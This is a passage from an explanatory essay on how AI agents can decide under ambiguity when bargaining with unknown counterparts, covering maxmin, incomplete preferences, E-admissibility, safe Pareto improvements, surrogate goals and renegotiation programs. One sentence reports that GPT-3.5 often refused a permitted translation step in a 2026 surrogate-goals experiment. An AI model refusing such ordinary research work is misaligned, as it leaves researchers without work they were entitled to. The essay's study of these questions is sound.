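The result is less useful to an agent facing a stranger. The generals are uncertain about something like the weather, but each one's strategy is a best reply to the strategy the other actually uses. In the claim game, the agent doesn't know its counterpart's strategy, a problem that an extended equilibrium would assume away. Because the claim game has no unknown factor like the weather, an extended equilibrium there is just a Nash equilibrium, and the game has several. The method would help more if the players already understood each other well but didn't know, for example, how many units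 there were to divide.

### Where the inputs would come from

Each rule replaces the Bayesian's single prior with something else that the designer has to supply.

| Rule | What it needs | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin | a credal set and α | ranges from past data; questions to the agent's owner |
| Neo-additive beliefs | a best guess *Q*, distrust δ and α | a model of the counterpart and its past accuracy; questions to the owner |
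| Smooth model | several distributions, their weights μ, and φ | experts or fitted models; questions to the owner |
| Multiplier preferences | a reference distribution *Q* and θ | a fitted model and its past errors |
| Minimax regret | the counterpart's possible moves and the best reply to each | the rules of the interaction; calculation or training |

Attitudes to ambiguity are easier to determine, because the agent acts for an owner who can answer questions. The designer could describe the partial-knowledge game to the owner and ask what sure payoff would be as good as claiming 50. If the answer is 32, α is 0.65 and, in the smooth model with equal weights, *k* is about 0.064. Several questions would be better than one, since people's answers vary. The values of *k* and θ also depend on the units of utility. If the designer switches to tenths of a unit, *k* must be divided by ten and θ multiplied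 by ten.

Beliefs about the counterpart are harder to obtain. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest two situations in which second-order beliefs arise naturally. A manager may have forecasts from several experts and a view of how credible each one is, or an analyst may know the parameters of a statistical model only roughly. Similarly, a designer with records of many earlier counterparts could use each type of counterpart as a distribution and its frequency as the weight.

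If the records come from a different population than the stranger, the designer can still base a best guess on them and widen the range around it. Hartmann and Kelsey propose that the amount of ambiguity depends on the size and shape of the credal set, not on where it lies. An urn with 40 balls of unknown color is equally ambiguous whether the rest are 20 white and 40 black or 10 white and 50 black. On this view, a designer could set the width of the range by how unfamiliar the stranger is and move its center as evidence comes in.

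When an agent knows nothing about its counterpart, minimax regret requires no probabilities, which makes it the easiest of these rules to apply to a small game. In larger problems, the difficulty is working out the best reply to every possible counterpart.

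## Leaving some options unranked

The rules so far all pick a single best option unless there is a tie. The economist Truman Bewley, the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley think that ambiguity should sometimes leave an agent with no preference between options. Suppose an agent knows only that *p*, the probability of a 70, lies between 0.1 and 0.5. They think it doesn't know enough to rank a claim of 50 against a claim of 30, and they see no need for it to be pessimistic about *p*.

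### Preferences with gaps

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) removes the completeness axiom from a later version of Savage's theory. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. The remaining axioms imply that the agent has a credal set and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. If the ranking of two options changes from one distribution to another, the agent has no preference between them. Maxmin instead keeps completeness and weakens the independence axiom, which Bewley keeps.

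An agent that leaves some options unranked isn't necessarily ambiguity averse. In Ellsberg's three-color problem, neither the bet on red nor the bet on black is better under every distribution, so the agent may choose red, as most people do, or black.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the usual test, which is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, but an agent with no preference may still have none. When *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5, a claim of 50 is worth between 25 and 45, while a claim of 30 is worth 30. A bonus of 1 for claiming 30 would raise its value to 31, and the two would still be unranked. The agent would prefer 30 only if the bonus exceeded 15.

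Bewley argues for incomplete preferences partly from the fact that people often disagree about joint decisions but rarely bet on them. Two Bayesians with the same goals and information who favor different decisions must have different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Incomplete preferences explain why people rarely do. If one business partner puts the chance of success between 0.2 and 0.6 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, no odds are attractive to both. They will bet only if one partner's lowest credible probability is above the other's highest. Bewley doubts that people avoid such bets because they suspect the other side knows more, though Chen's experiments suggest that this suspicion matters more than Bewley allowed.

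### Three rules for excluding options

Even without a full ranking, an agent can exclude some options. Three rules do this with increasing strictness:

- Interval dominance excludes an option if its highest expected utility over the credal set is below the lowest expected utility of some other option.
- Maximality, which Walley favors, excludes an option only if some other single option is better under every distribution in the set.
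- E-admissibility, which Levi favors, permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares decision rules using a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent chooses one of six options.

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected payoff | Rules that keep it |
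|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | all three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | all three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | all three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Interval dominance removes only option 4, which averages at most 2.30, while option 5 always gives 2.35. Maximality also removes option 6, because option 1 has a higher expected payoff at every credible probability of heads. Interval dominance keeps option 6 because it compares only the ranges of the two options' expected payoffs, which overlap, and does not account for both options depending on the same coin.

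Maxmin picks option 5, but E-admissibility rules it out because some other option is better at every probability of heads. Option 2 is better when that probability is below about 0.41, and option 3 is better when it is above 0.35. Maximality keeps option 5 because no single option beats it at every probability.

An option that passes one of the three rules also passes any looser one. Interval dominance requires the least computation. With 1,000 options, Troffaes's formulas need 2,000 worst-case or best-case calculations for interval dominance and 999,000 for maximality, so an agent with many options can use interval dominance first to shorten the list.

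In the claim game with no information, no rule excludes any of the three claims, because each is the best reply to something the counterpart might do. In the partial-knowledge version, even interval dominance excludes a claim of 70, because it earns nothing while a claim of 30 earns 30. The other two claims remain under all three rules, because the credal set includes values of *p* above and below 0.4, the point where the better claim changes.

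### Safe options that are never best

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, 2003) uses a simpler example to contrast E-admissibility with worst-case choice. One of two states will occur, and the first has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Option *f* pays 1 in the first state, option *g* pays 1 in the second, and option *h* pays 0.4 in both.

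| Rule | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| Maxmin | *h* |
| E-admissibility | *f*, *g* |
| Maximality | *f*, *g*, *h* |

Maxmin selects *h* because *f* and *g* could each be worth as little as 0.25. But whatever the probability is, at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility rules out *h*.

Levi thinks maximality is also too permissive here. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) describes an agent who knows nothing about the odds and can take one of two gambles or refuse both. One gamble wins $55 in the first of two states and loses $45 in the second, and the other does the reverse. For any probability, one of the gambles gains at least $5 on average, so refusing is never best. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, refusing is best whenever the first state's probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility permits refusing only in the second case.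 Maximality permits it in both, because it compares options two at a time and neither gamble is better than refusing under every distribution. Levi objects that this ignores relevant information about the payoffs.

The objection is strong, but E-admissibility also has a drawback. With the first pair of gambles, it lets the agent refuse to bet if only one gamble is available, but not if both are. Levi accepts this because choosing an option commits the agent only to thinking that option is best under at least one distribution the agent hasn't ruled out.

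A counterpart could exploit this dependence on the menu by offering the side bet from the discussion of minimax regret, which the agent can accept instead of making a claim and which pays 80 if the counterpart claims 70. In the partial-knowledge game, the bet is worth 80*p* on average. It beats a claim of 30 when *p* is above 0.375, and a claim of 50 beats a claim of 30 when *p* is below 0.4. A claim of 30 is therefore never best once the bet is available, so E-admissibility excludes the agent's only safe claim, which maximality would have kept.

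These disagreements largely disappear if the agent can randomize. Tossing a fair coin between *f* and *g* gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state, so maximality and maxmin both reject *h*. In Troffaes's example, choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 averages 2.40 on either heads or tails, which beats option 5. In the claim game with the side bet, claiming 50 with probability 8/13 and otherwise taking the bet has an expected payoff of about 30.8 for every *p*. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options when every such mixture is available, provided the credal set includes its boundary. Levi replies that such situations are the exception. They may be more common for software, which can easily draw random numbers, as long as the counterpart can't see the draw before it moves.

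*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. An option that survives maximality at least matches each rival under some distribution, but that distribution may differ from rival to rival. The proposed rule permits the option only if those distributions are as close together as the designer requires. Option 5 needs a probability of heads of at most 0.35 to match option 3 and at least 0.4125 to match option 2, so it passes if the designer allows a gap of 0.0625 in the probability of heads.

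### When nearly everything is permitted

The main objection is that these rules often give an agent too little guidance. If the agent knows nothing about its counterpart, they allow it to claim 30, 50 or 70, which doesn't narrow its choice. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that this leads to paralysis and reveals a fault in the underlying account of belief. Defenders answer that the account is meant to represent options the agent can't compare, so it isn't a fault when such options turn up. That is a fair defense of incomplete preferences as a description of what the agent knows, but an AI agent still has to choose a claim to submit.

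Learning may not narrow the agent's options either. Suppose a counterpart is either tough or mild. A tough counterpart claims 70 with probability 0.8, a mild one claims 70 with probability 0.2, and both otherwise claim 50. If the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 that the counterpart is tough credible, and updates each one by Bayes' rule, the range will still be 0 to 1 after any number of 50s. However many 50s the agent sees, a starting probability close enough to 1 will still be close to 1 after updating.

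The agent can learn if it rules out the extremes. If it starts with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, four 50s in a row lower the top of the range to about 0.28. The highest credible probability of another 70 is then about 0.37, which is below 0.4, so only a claim of 50 remains permissible. Walley considered it natural that an agent starting from complete ignorance learns nothing, but noted that one starting close to ignorance can still reach reasonable conclusions. Designers who want an agent to learn in this way should therefore avoid giving it the widest possible credal set.

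### Choosing among the survivors

Bewley's answer is to stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Bewley calls this inertia and presents it as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. In the partial-knowledge game, an agent keeps making its default claim, whether that is 30 or 50.

Inertia protects the agent from some bad sequences of trades. Suppose the agent is about to claim 50, and someone offers it a guaranteed 30 instead. The same person then offers to let it go back to claiming 50 for a fee of 1. Each trade is between unranked options, so an agent that chose freely might accept both and pay 1 to end up where it started. An agent with inertia refuses both. Schervish and colleagues prove that under maxmin, maximality or E-admissibility, bets that an agent strictly prefers to not betting can't add up to a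 sure loss. Their proof doesn't cover trades that the agent merely finds permissible, such as these two.

Inertia can leave an agent open to exploitation when someone else sets the status quo. If a counterpart drafts the agreement and enters 30 as the agent's claim, the agent will leave it there, and the counterpart can safely claim 70. Gilboa and Wang (2017) point out in *On Deciding When to Decide* that a default can carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions may be wise to keep the default contribution if a benevolent administrator set it to what most people choose. By the same reasoning, an agent has reason to be suspicious of a default set by a rival.

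In one version of Bewley's theory, the status quo is whatever the person planned before the new alternatives appeared. An owner could therefore remedy the problem by giving the agent a standing plan to claim 50 from strangers. The agent would then treat the counterpart's draft as a new alternative and reject it. This works only if the owner sets the plan before the counterpart can influence it.

Another approach is to apply a second rule to the remaining options. In Levi's theory, the agent considers security, or how bad an option's outcome could be, only after E-admissibility has excluded some options. If the agent measures security by the lowest expected payoff, it chooses option 3 rather than option 5 in Troffaes's example, and claims 30 in the claim game. The default then no longer affects the agent's choice, but a counterpart that knows the rule can still claim 70.

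Jansen and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the credal set favors each option. A claim of 50 is best for values of *p* from 0.1 to 0.4, and a claim of 30 only from 0.4 to 0.5, so an agent that chose the option with more support would claim 50. A counterpart that expected this would also do best to claim 50. But if the counterpart claims 70 anyway, the agent gets nothing. The measure also treats equal intervals of *p* as equally important, which resembles the uniform prior that the agent declined to adopt.

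The agent could also choose freely. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses a proposal that relies on AI agents having this kind of freedom. Under the proposal, the agent has no preference between courses of events that differ in when someone shuts it down, so it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to another. Free choice among claims is riskier because the software still has to determine the choice somehow. For example, if the agent takes the first permissible claim on a list, a counterpart that orders the list controls the result.

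A random draw avoids this. If the agent tosses a fair coin between 30 and 50, the counterpart's best reply is to claim 50, because a claim of 70 would earn it only 35 on average. The agent then averages 40. If the agent instead draws from all three claims with equal probability, the counterpart's best reply is still 50, but the agent averages only 26.7, less than it would get by always claiming 30.

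Finally, the agent could ask its owner, who may know more about the counterpart or have a view on whether the possible gain from claiming 50 justifies the risk. But asking takes time, and if the counterpart chose the default that applies in the meantime, it benefits from the delay. An agent with wide credal sets would also have to ask about almost everything, so a designer might limit questions to high-stakes choices.

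The table compares these methods in the partial-knowledge game when the counterpart can set the agent's default claim.

| Tie-breaker | Default of 30 | Default of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 30 | 50 |
| Best worst case among survivors | 30 | 30 |
| Most support in the credal set | 50 | 50 |
| Fair coin | 30 or 50 | 30 or 50 |
| Ask the owner | 30 until the owner answers | 50 until the owner answers |

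A counterpart gains from setting the default only in the first and last rows. For an agent that often deals with strangers, a standing plan from its owner looks like the best of these tie-breakers, since it keeps the protection of inertia without letting the counterpart pick the starting point. (Safe Pareto improvements are also measured against a default.)

### Discarding strategies in rounds

Sets of beliefs can also help players reason about each other. Game theorists often want players to be cautious, allowing for every move the others could make, and also to reason strategically, ruling out moves that no sensible opponent would make. In 1992 the economist Larry Samuelson pointed out that these aims conflict, because a single probability distribution can't assign the same move both a positive probability and zero probability.

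*Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity* (Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin, 2019) resolves the conflict by letting a player hold several beliefs at once. One belief can allow for every move while another rules out the unreasonable ones. A player counts as rational only if its strategy is a best reply to every one of these beliefs.

Their simplest example has two players, Ann and Bob. Ann's payoff comes first.

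| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays T | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

For Bob, L weakly dominates R, since it is just as good if Ann plays T and better if she plays D. With suitable beliefs, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Bob is cautious, so one of his beliefs gives D some positive probability *d*. Under that belief, L is worth 1 + *d* and R is worth 1 − *d*, so he plays L.
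2. Ann has one belief in which Bob certainly plays L. As a precaution, she has another in which he plays L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1. T earns her 1 under the first belief and 0.9 under the second, while D earns 0 and 0.1, so she plays T.
3. Bob follows this reasoning and adds a belief in which Ann certainly plays T. L and R are equally good under that belief, but only L is also best under his cautious one, so he still plays L.

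The result is the same as deleting R because it is weakly dominated, and then deleting D because it is worse than T once R is gone. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin prove that in every finite game, if players are rational in this sense, cautious, and expect the same of each other at every level of reasoning, the strategies they may choose are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Here, a player expects something of the others if at least one of the player's beliefs gives positive probability to everything consistent with that expectation and zero probability to everything else. When the deletion takes more than one round, a single belief is not enough.

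The standard is much stricter than E-admissibility, which requires an option to be best under at least one distribution. Often no strategy meets it. If Ann's cautious belief gave R a probability above one half, T would be best under one of her beliefs and D under the other, so no choice of hers would be rational under the theory. The theorem therefore covers only players who have a reply that is best under all their beliefs. It gives no guidance to an agent in the partial-knowledge claim game, because no claim is best for every *p* from 0.1 to 0.5.

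Deleting dominated strategies doesn't narrow the original claim game either, since none of its three claims is dominated. It would help if both players could also claim 40. A claim of 50 would then weakly dominate a claim of 40, because both succeed against 30, 40 and 50 and both fail against 70. The agent could drop 40 without knowing anything about its counterpart. To stop preparing for a counterpart that claims 40, it would also need to believe that the counterpart is cautious and reasons in the same way.

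## Changes that help whatever the counterpart does

Dominance could not settle the claim game, but it becomes more useful if the players can change the game before they play it. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents play a game that leaves every party at least as well off as the default, however the default would have gone. Agents can therefore recognize the benefit of such a change without assigning probabilities to each other's behavior. It is harder to determine whether one agent should offer the change without knowing what the other will do.

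### The Demand Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want to annex the desert between them because geologists have found oil there. Each parliament appoints a delegate, who can demand the desert with an army (DM), raise an army without demanding the desert (RM), send only the country's leader to demand it (DL), or do neither (RL). Aliceland's payoff comes first.

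| | Bobbesia: DM | Bobbesia: RM | Bobbesia: DL | Bobbesia: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: DM | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: RM | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland: DL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland: RL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can overrun one without, so both armed options beat both unarmed ones whatever the other country does. The delegates must therefore choose between demanding with an army (DM) and refraining with one (RM). If both countries choose DM, they fight a devastating war, worth −3 to each. Either country might demand while the other refrains, but no agreed theory of equilibrium selection determines which, so both may demand and end up at war.

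The parliaments trust their delegates' judgment more than their own, but they can't say how likely war is, so they compare instructions only by dominance. They accept a new instruction only if both countries do at least as well as under the default, however the delegates would have played. This standard allows no regret relative to the default, whereas minimax regret accepts some if every alternative risks more.

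An ordinary disarmament treaty fails the test. If both countries give up their armies and change nothing else, each delegate does better by demanding than by refraining (1 instead of 0, or 2 instead of 1). Both send their leaders, and each country gets 1. A country whose delegate would have won the whole desert then gets 1 instead of 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution adds a second instruction, which limits the delegates to DL or RL and requires them to treat two unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side, although the real payoff is 1.

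| Who demands the desert | Default payoffs | Payoffs the delegates act on | Real payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates bargain over the same payoffs as before, so they have no reason to demand more or less. Only the result of a clash is different. If each delegate would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the delegates would never have gone to war, the change leaves the countries' payoffs the same. The parliaments can approve it without knowing which of these is true.

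### What the guarantee assumes

Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the delegates would reach in game *G*, and let *u*ᵢ be the real utility of principal *i* (a principal is whoever the delegate acts for, here a parliament). A game *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every principal *i*, with certainty.

The principals don't know Π, so they need some assumption about how the outcomes of different games are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer use two:

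- Delegates never play strictly dominated moves, and removing such moves from a game does not change how they play it.
- If two games without dominated moves have the same form, delegates play them the same way. Games have the same form if renaming the moves, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding a constant turns one game into the other.

The proof for the Demand Game uses the assumption about dominated moves to delete DL and RL from the original game. The remaining game has the same payoffs as the delegates' new game, with DM renamed DL and RM renamed RL. The assumption about games of the same form then implies that the delegates reach (DL, DL) in the new game exactly when they would have reached (DM, DM) in the old one, and likewise for the other three outcomes. Each real payoff in the table above is at least as high as the default payoff in its row, which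 completes the proof.

Both assumptions can fail. A delegate that can make commitments, or that plays the same game many times, may have good reason to choose a dominated move. The names of the options can also affect play. Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, and a demand backed by soldiers may stand out differently from one made by a visiting leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game, so two games with different contexts do not count as having the same form. The theorem then still holds, but it applies to fewer games. A designer would still have to check that an AI delegate bargains just as cautiously when it knows that the "war" is pretend.

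Finding an SPI under these assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. It requires finding, inside the original game, a copy of the reduced game in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone. This is hard because there can be many possible matches, but there are few if most moves are dominated and can be removed. The problem is also easy if the principals can invent new moves and assign them any achievable outcome, including lotteries. They then only need to find a possible default outcome that another outcome improves on for everyone. The claim game has several. For example, if one agent claims 50 and the other claims 70, both get nothing, although both could have had 30.

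The same reasoning can help a third party that chooses a game for others to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, compare versions of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. One version removes a dominated move and changes every remaining payoff *x* to 2*x* + 4. Each outcome of this version is better for both players than the outcome it replaces, so a friend of both should choose it without predicting who gives way. The friend cannot use this method to choose between Chicken and a sure $5 for each player, because that choice depends on how they would play Chicken. Like Bewley's incomplete preferences, the method leaves some options unranked.

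The 2025 paper also allows arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond. Deciding whether one game on a given list is a safe improvement on another is then co-NP-complete, which is also believed to be intractable in general. But for most natural assumptions, including the two above, a few simple rules of inference are enough. For example, if game A corresponds to B and B to C, then combining the two correspondences gives one from A to C. An efficient algorithm can apply these rules repeatedly to find every safe improvement that follows from the assumptions.

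### Promises the other side can check

Aliceland should disarm only if Bobbesia does too, since an army that meets no army wins 5. Each parliament could therefore tell its delegate to play the new game if the other side's instructions match its own and to play DM otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can support any SPI as an equilibrium, provided the default gives each player at least the payoff a hostile opponent could hold it to. The instructions must be visible and binding, as with a published contract or a program on a blockchain.

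Sometimes only one side needs to make such a commitment. In another of their examples, two owners deploy robots that must each choose between two projects. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so Robot 2 restricts access to it, which slows both robots. Owner 1 can forbid stealing and adjust Robot 1's payoffs so that the choice of project stays as difficult as before. Robot 2 then has no reason to restrict access. The owners' payoffs in the four possible outcomes change from (2, 4), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (4, 2) to (3, 5), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (5, 3), so both owners gain in every case.

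It is difficult to prove that a delegate really treats a harmless outcome as a disaster, and perhaps impossible when the principals make the decisions themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. In its main example, two countries dispute part of a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by announcing the claim. Claiming the whole seaway is dominated, so by default the countries argue over the disputed part.

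Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the countries play a "token game" first. Each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. They have already promised which lottery over real actions they will carry out for each combination of words.

| Papers | Payoffs without the token game | Lottery the countries carry out | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
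| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 20% joint control; 40% each for (8, −1) and (−1, 8) | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 2/3 (8, −1); 1/3 (−1, 8) | 5, 2 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | 1/2 joint control; 1/2 war | −4, −4 |

The outcomes worth (8, −1) and (−1, 8) arise when both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy. Neither country would choose this by default, but it produces the most total value. Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the token game has the same form as the original dispute. The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, which doesn't fit that formula, but the even lottery in the table does. A coin toss between (8, −1) and (−1, 8) would give each country an average of 3.5, which neither would accept if it expected to win 5 by sending its navy.

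This kind of promise is easier to enforce than one about a delegate's motives, but it can't remove as much of the harm. The countries play the token game themselves and know the real stakes, so a clash has to remain bad enough to keep them as cautious as before. In the Demand Game, the delegates only believe that a clash is harmful, or act as if it were, so the real harm can disappear.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises not to use certain moves. Deciding whether a safe promise of this kind exists is NP-complete. If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and can jointly commit to act on it, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) exists whenever at least one outcome left after removing dominated moves is inefficient.

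### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob can give his AI agent an additional goal, so that it cares exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

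Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that the agent cares equally about both threats. Baumann's later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, identifies private information as an obstacle, because each side may not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

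Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can hold such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each. They compared four methods:

- Tell the model about the surrogate goal in its instructions.
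- Ask the model in separate conversations to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- Do the same with a model specially trained to translate.
- Train the model on examples so that it responds directly to both threats in the same way.

Training on examples matched the two responses best, the three-step methods came close, and simple instructions did much worse. The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, they changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for training on examples and over 10 for simple instructions without step-by-step reasoning.

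The models date from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, GPT-3.5, often refused to translate. No one played the threatener, so the experiment shows that an agent can respond to the two threats alike, but not whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless one. The researchers also had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats, because strong models otherwise often gave in to these as readily as to real ones.

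### Better than the default, but perhaps not best

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the argument for SPIs. Aliceland can show that the new instructions beat telling its delegate to play the original game, but this doesn't show that they beat its other options. For example, Aliceland could order its delegate to demand the desert with an army whatever happens, in the hope that Bobbesia backs down. The proof doesn't compare the SPI with that order.

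One reply is to find a change that improves on any default at all. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, do this with renegotiation programs. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which can be anything, and works as follows:

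1. If the other program does not renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, carry out the default outcome.

In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. This could happen if each assistant insists on its owner's favorite slot because it expects the other to give in. If both were programmed to renegotiate after a clash and settle on slot 3, each owner would get 1 instead.

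An order to demand the desert no matter what can also be the default in such a program. If Bobbesia backs down, Aliceland's program does what the order alone would have done. If both sides demand the desert and both renegotiate, they can replace the war with something less harmful. The replacement need not be peaceful, but it could be a lottery that gives each country the territory with the same probability that it would have won the war.

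Oesterheld has also suggested that a principal adopt the surrogate goal first and make its other bargaining decisions afterward, so that it never has to weigh adopting the goal against those decisions. Timing matters because a principal that has already committed to a demand can no longer follow this order.

### Disagreement over which improvement to use

Several SPIs may be available, and the players may disagree about which to use, just as they disagreed about the original game. In the Demand Game, war could be replaced by an outcome worth (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). If Aliceland's program proposes the first and Bobbesia's the second, the proposals don't match and the war goes ahead.

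DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. The players have little reason to argue about the rule, because each can adjust its own set to offset any advantage the rule might give the other.

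A player that adds generous outcomes to its set may end up with one of them when it could have had something better. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each player add only outcomes that raise the other's payoff to a floor and no further, where the floor is the lowest payoff the other player gets in any efficient outcome. Since the other player would get at least this much from any efficient deal, the offer gives it no reason to hold out. Each program can also read the other's set before announcing its own, so it can offer the floor only where it would otherwise have done worse. If both players follow this policy, their sets overlap and each gets at least its floor.

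In the claim game, the efficient outcomes split the 100 units 70 to 30, 50 to 50 or 30 to 70, so the floor is 30. With this floor, an agent that claims 50 when its counterpart claims 70 would get 30 instead of nothing. That is as much as a maxmin agent secures by claiming 30, and the agent keeps its chance of getting 50. But the floor applies only if the counterpart also runs a suitable program, whereas claiming 30 is safe against any counterpart.

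DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing above the floor. In the full Demand Game the floor is −5, which is worse than war. It is this low because an outcome in which one country overruns the other is efficient, since no other outcome gives the winner as much as 5. If the countries first remove the dominated moves, the floor rises to 0. The method's protection therefore depends on which outcomes the players include when they describe the game.

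### Whether a safety net invites higher demands

Making a clash less harmful may make each side more willing to risk one. In the original claim game, claiming 70 is better than claiming 50 only if the counterpart is more than 2.5 times as likely to claim 30 as to claim 50. If a clash gives each agent 30 instead of nothing, the counterpart only has to be more likely to claim 30 than 50. Two claims of 70 also become an equilibrium, and agents that settled into it would each get 30 every time instead of a possible 50.

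The Demand Game avoids this by having the delegates treat a harmless clash as if it were war. The parliaments could still undo the benefit by appointing more aggressive delegates, since they know war is ruled out. A counterpart that expects this may refuse to join.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. The agenda discusses two conditions an agent could meet to reassure its counterpart.

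- Participation independence: the agent demands the same amount as it would if the counterpart had not joined the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: the agent demands the same amount as it would if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60 percent of some resource whether or not the counterpart joins, because it expects most counterparts to join and the clashes to be harmless. If it had known that this counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded only 50 percent. Participation independence is easy to justify because a counterpart faces the same demand whether it joins or refuses. The case for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. It ensures that adopting an SPI cannot make conflict with outsiders more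 likely by raising the agent's demands.

Foreknowledge independence would also be harder to achieve. In Oesterheld's example, someone plans to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years, and because of that plan they make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the AI. The condition would rule out these changes, even though they happen long before any bargaining starts.

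### Why joining depends on beliefs

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) guarantees that if everyone adopts the change, no one is worse off than they would have been without it. This guarantee requires no probabilities, but an agent deciding whether to offer the change also has to consider how counterparts that won't adopt it will treat an agent that would.

Suppose an agent claims 50, and its possible counterparts claim 70 with probability 0.3 and 50 otherwise. Half of the counterparts will renegotiate a clash to 30 each, and half never renegotiate. An agent that doesn't renegotiate gets nothing from a clash and averages 35. An agent that does renegotiate averages 44 against the first half and 35 against the second, or 39.5 overall. But if the counterparts that never renegotiate see its willingness to do so as weakness, they may claim 70 more often. If they claim 70 more than 48 percent of the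 time, the agent does better not offering to renegotiate.

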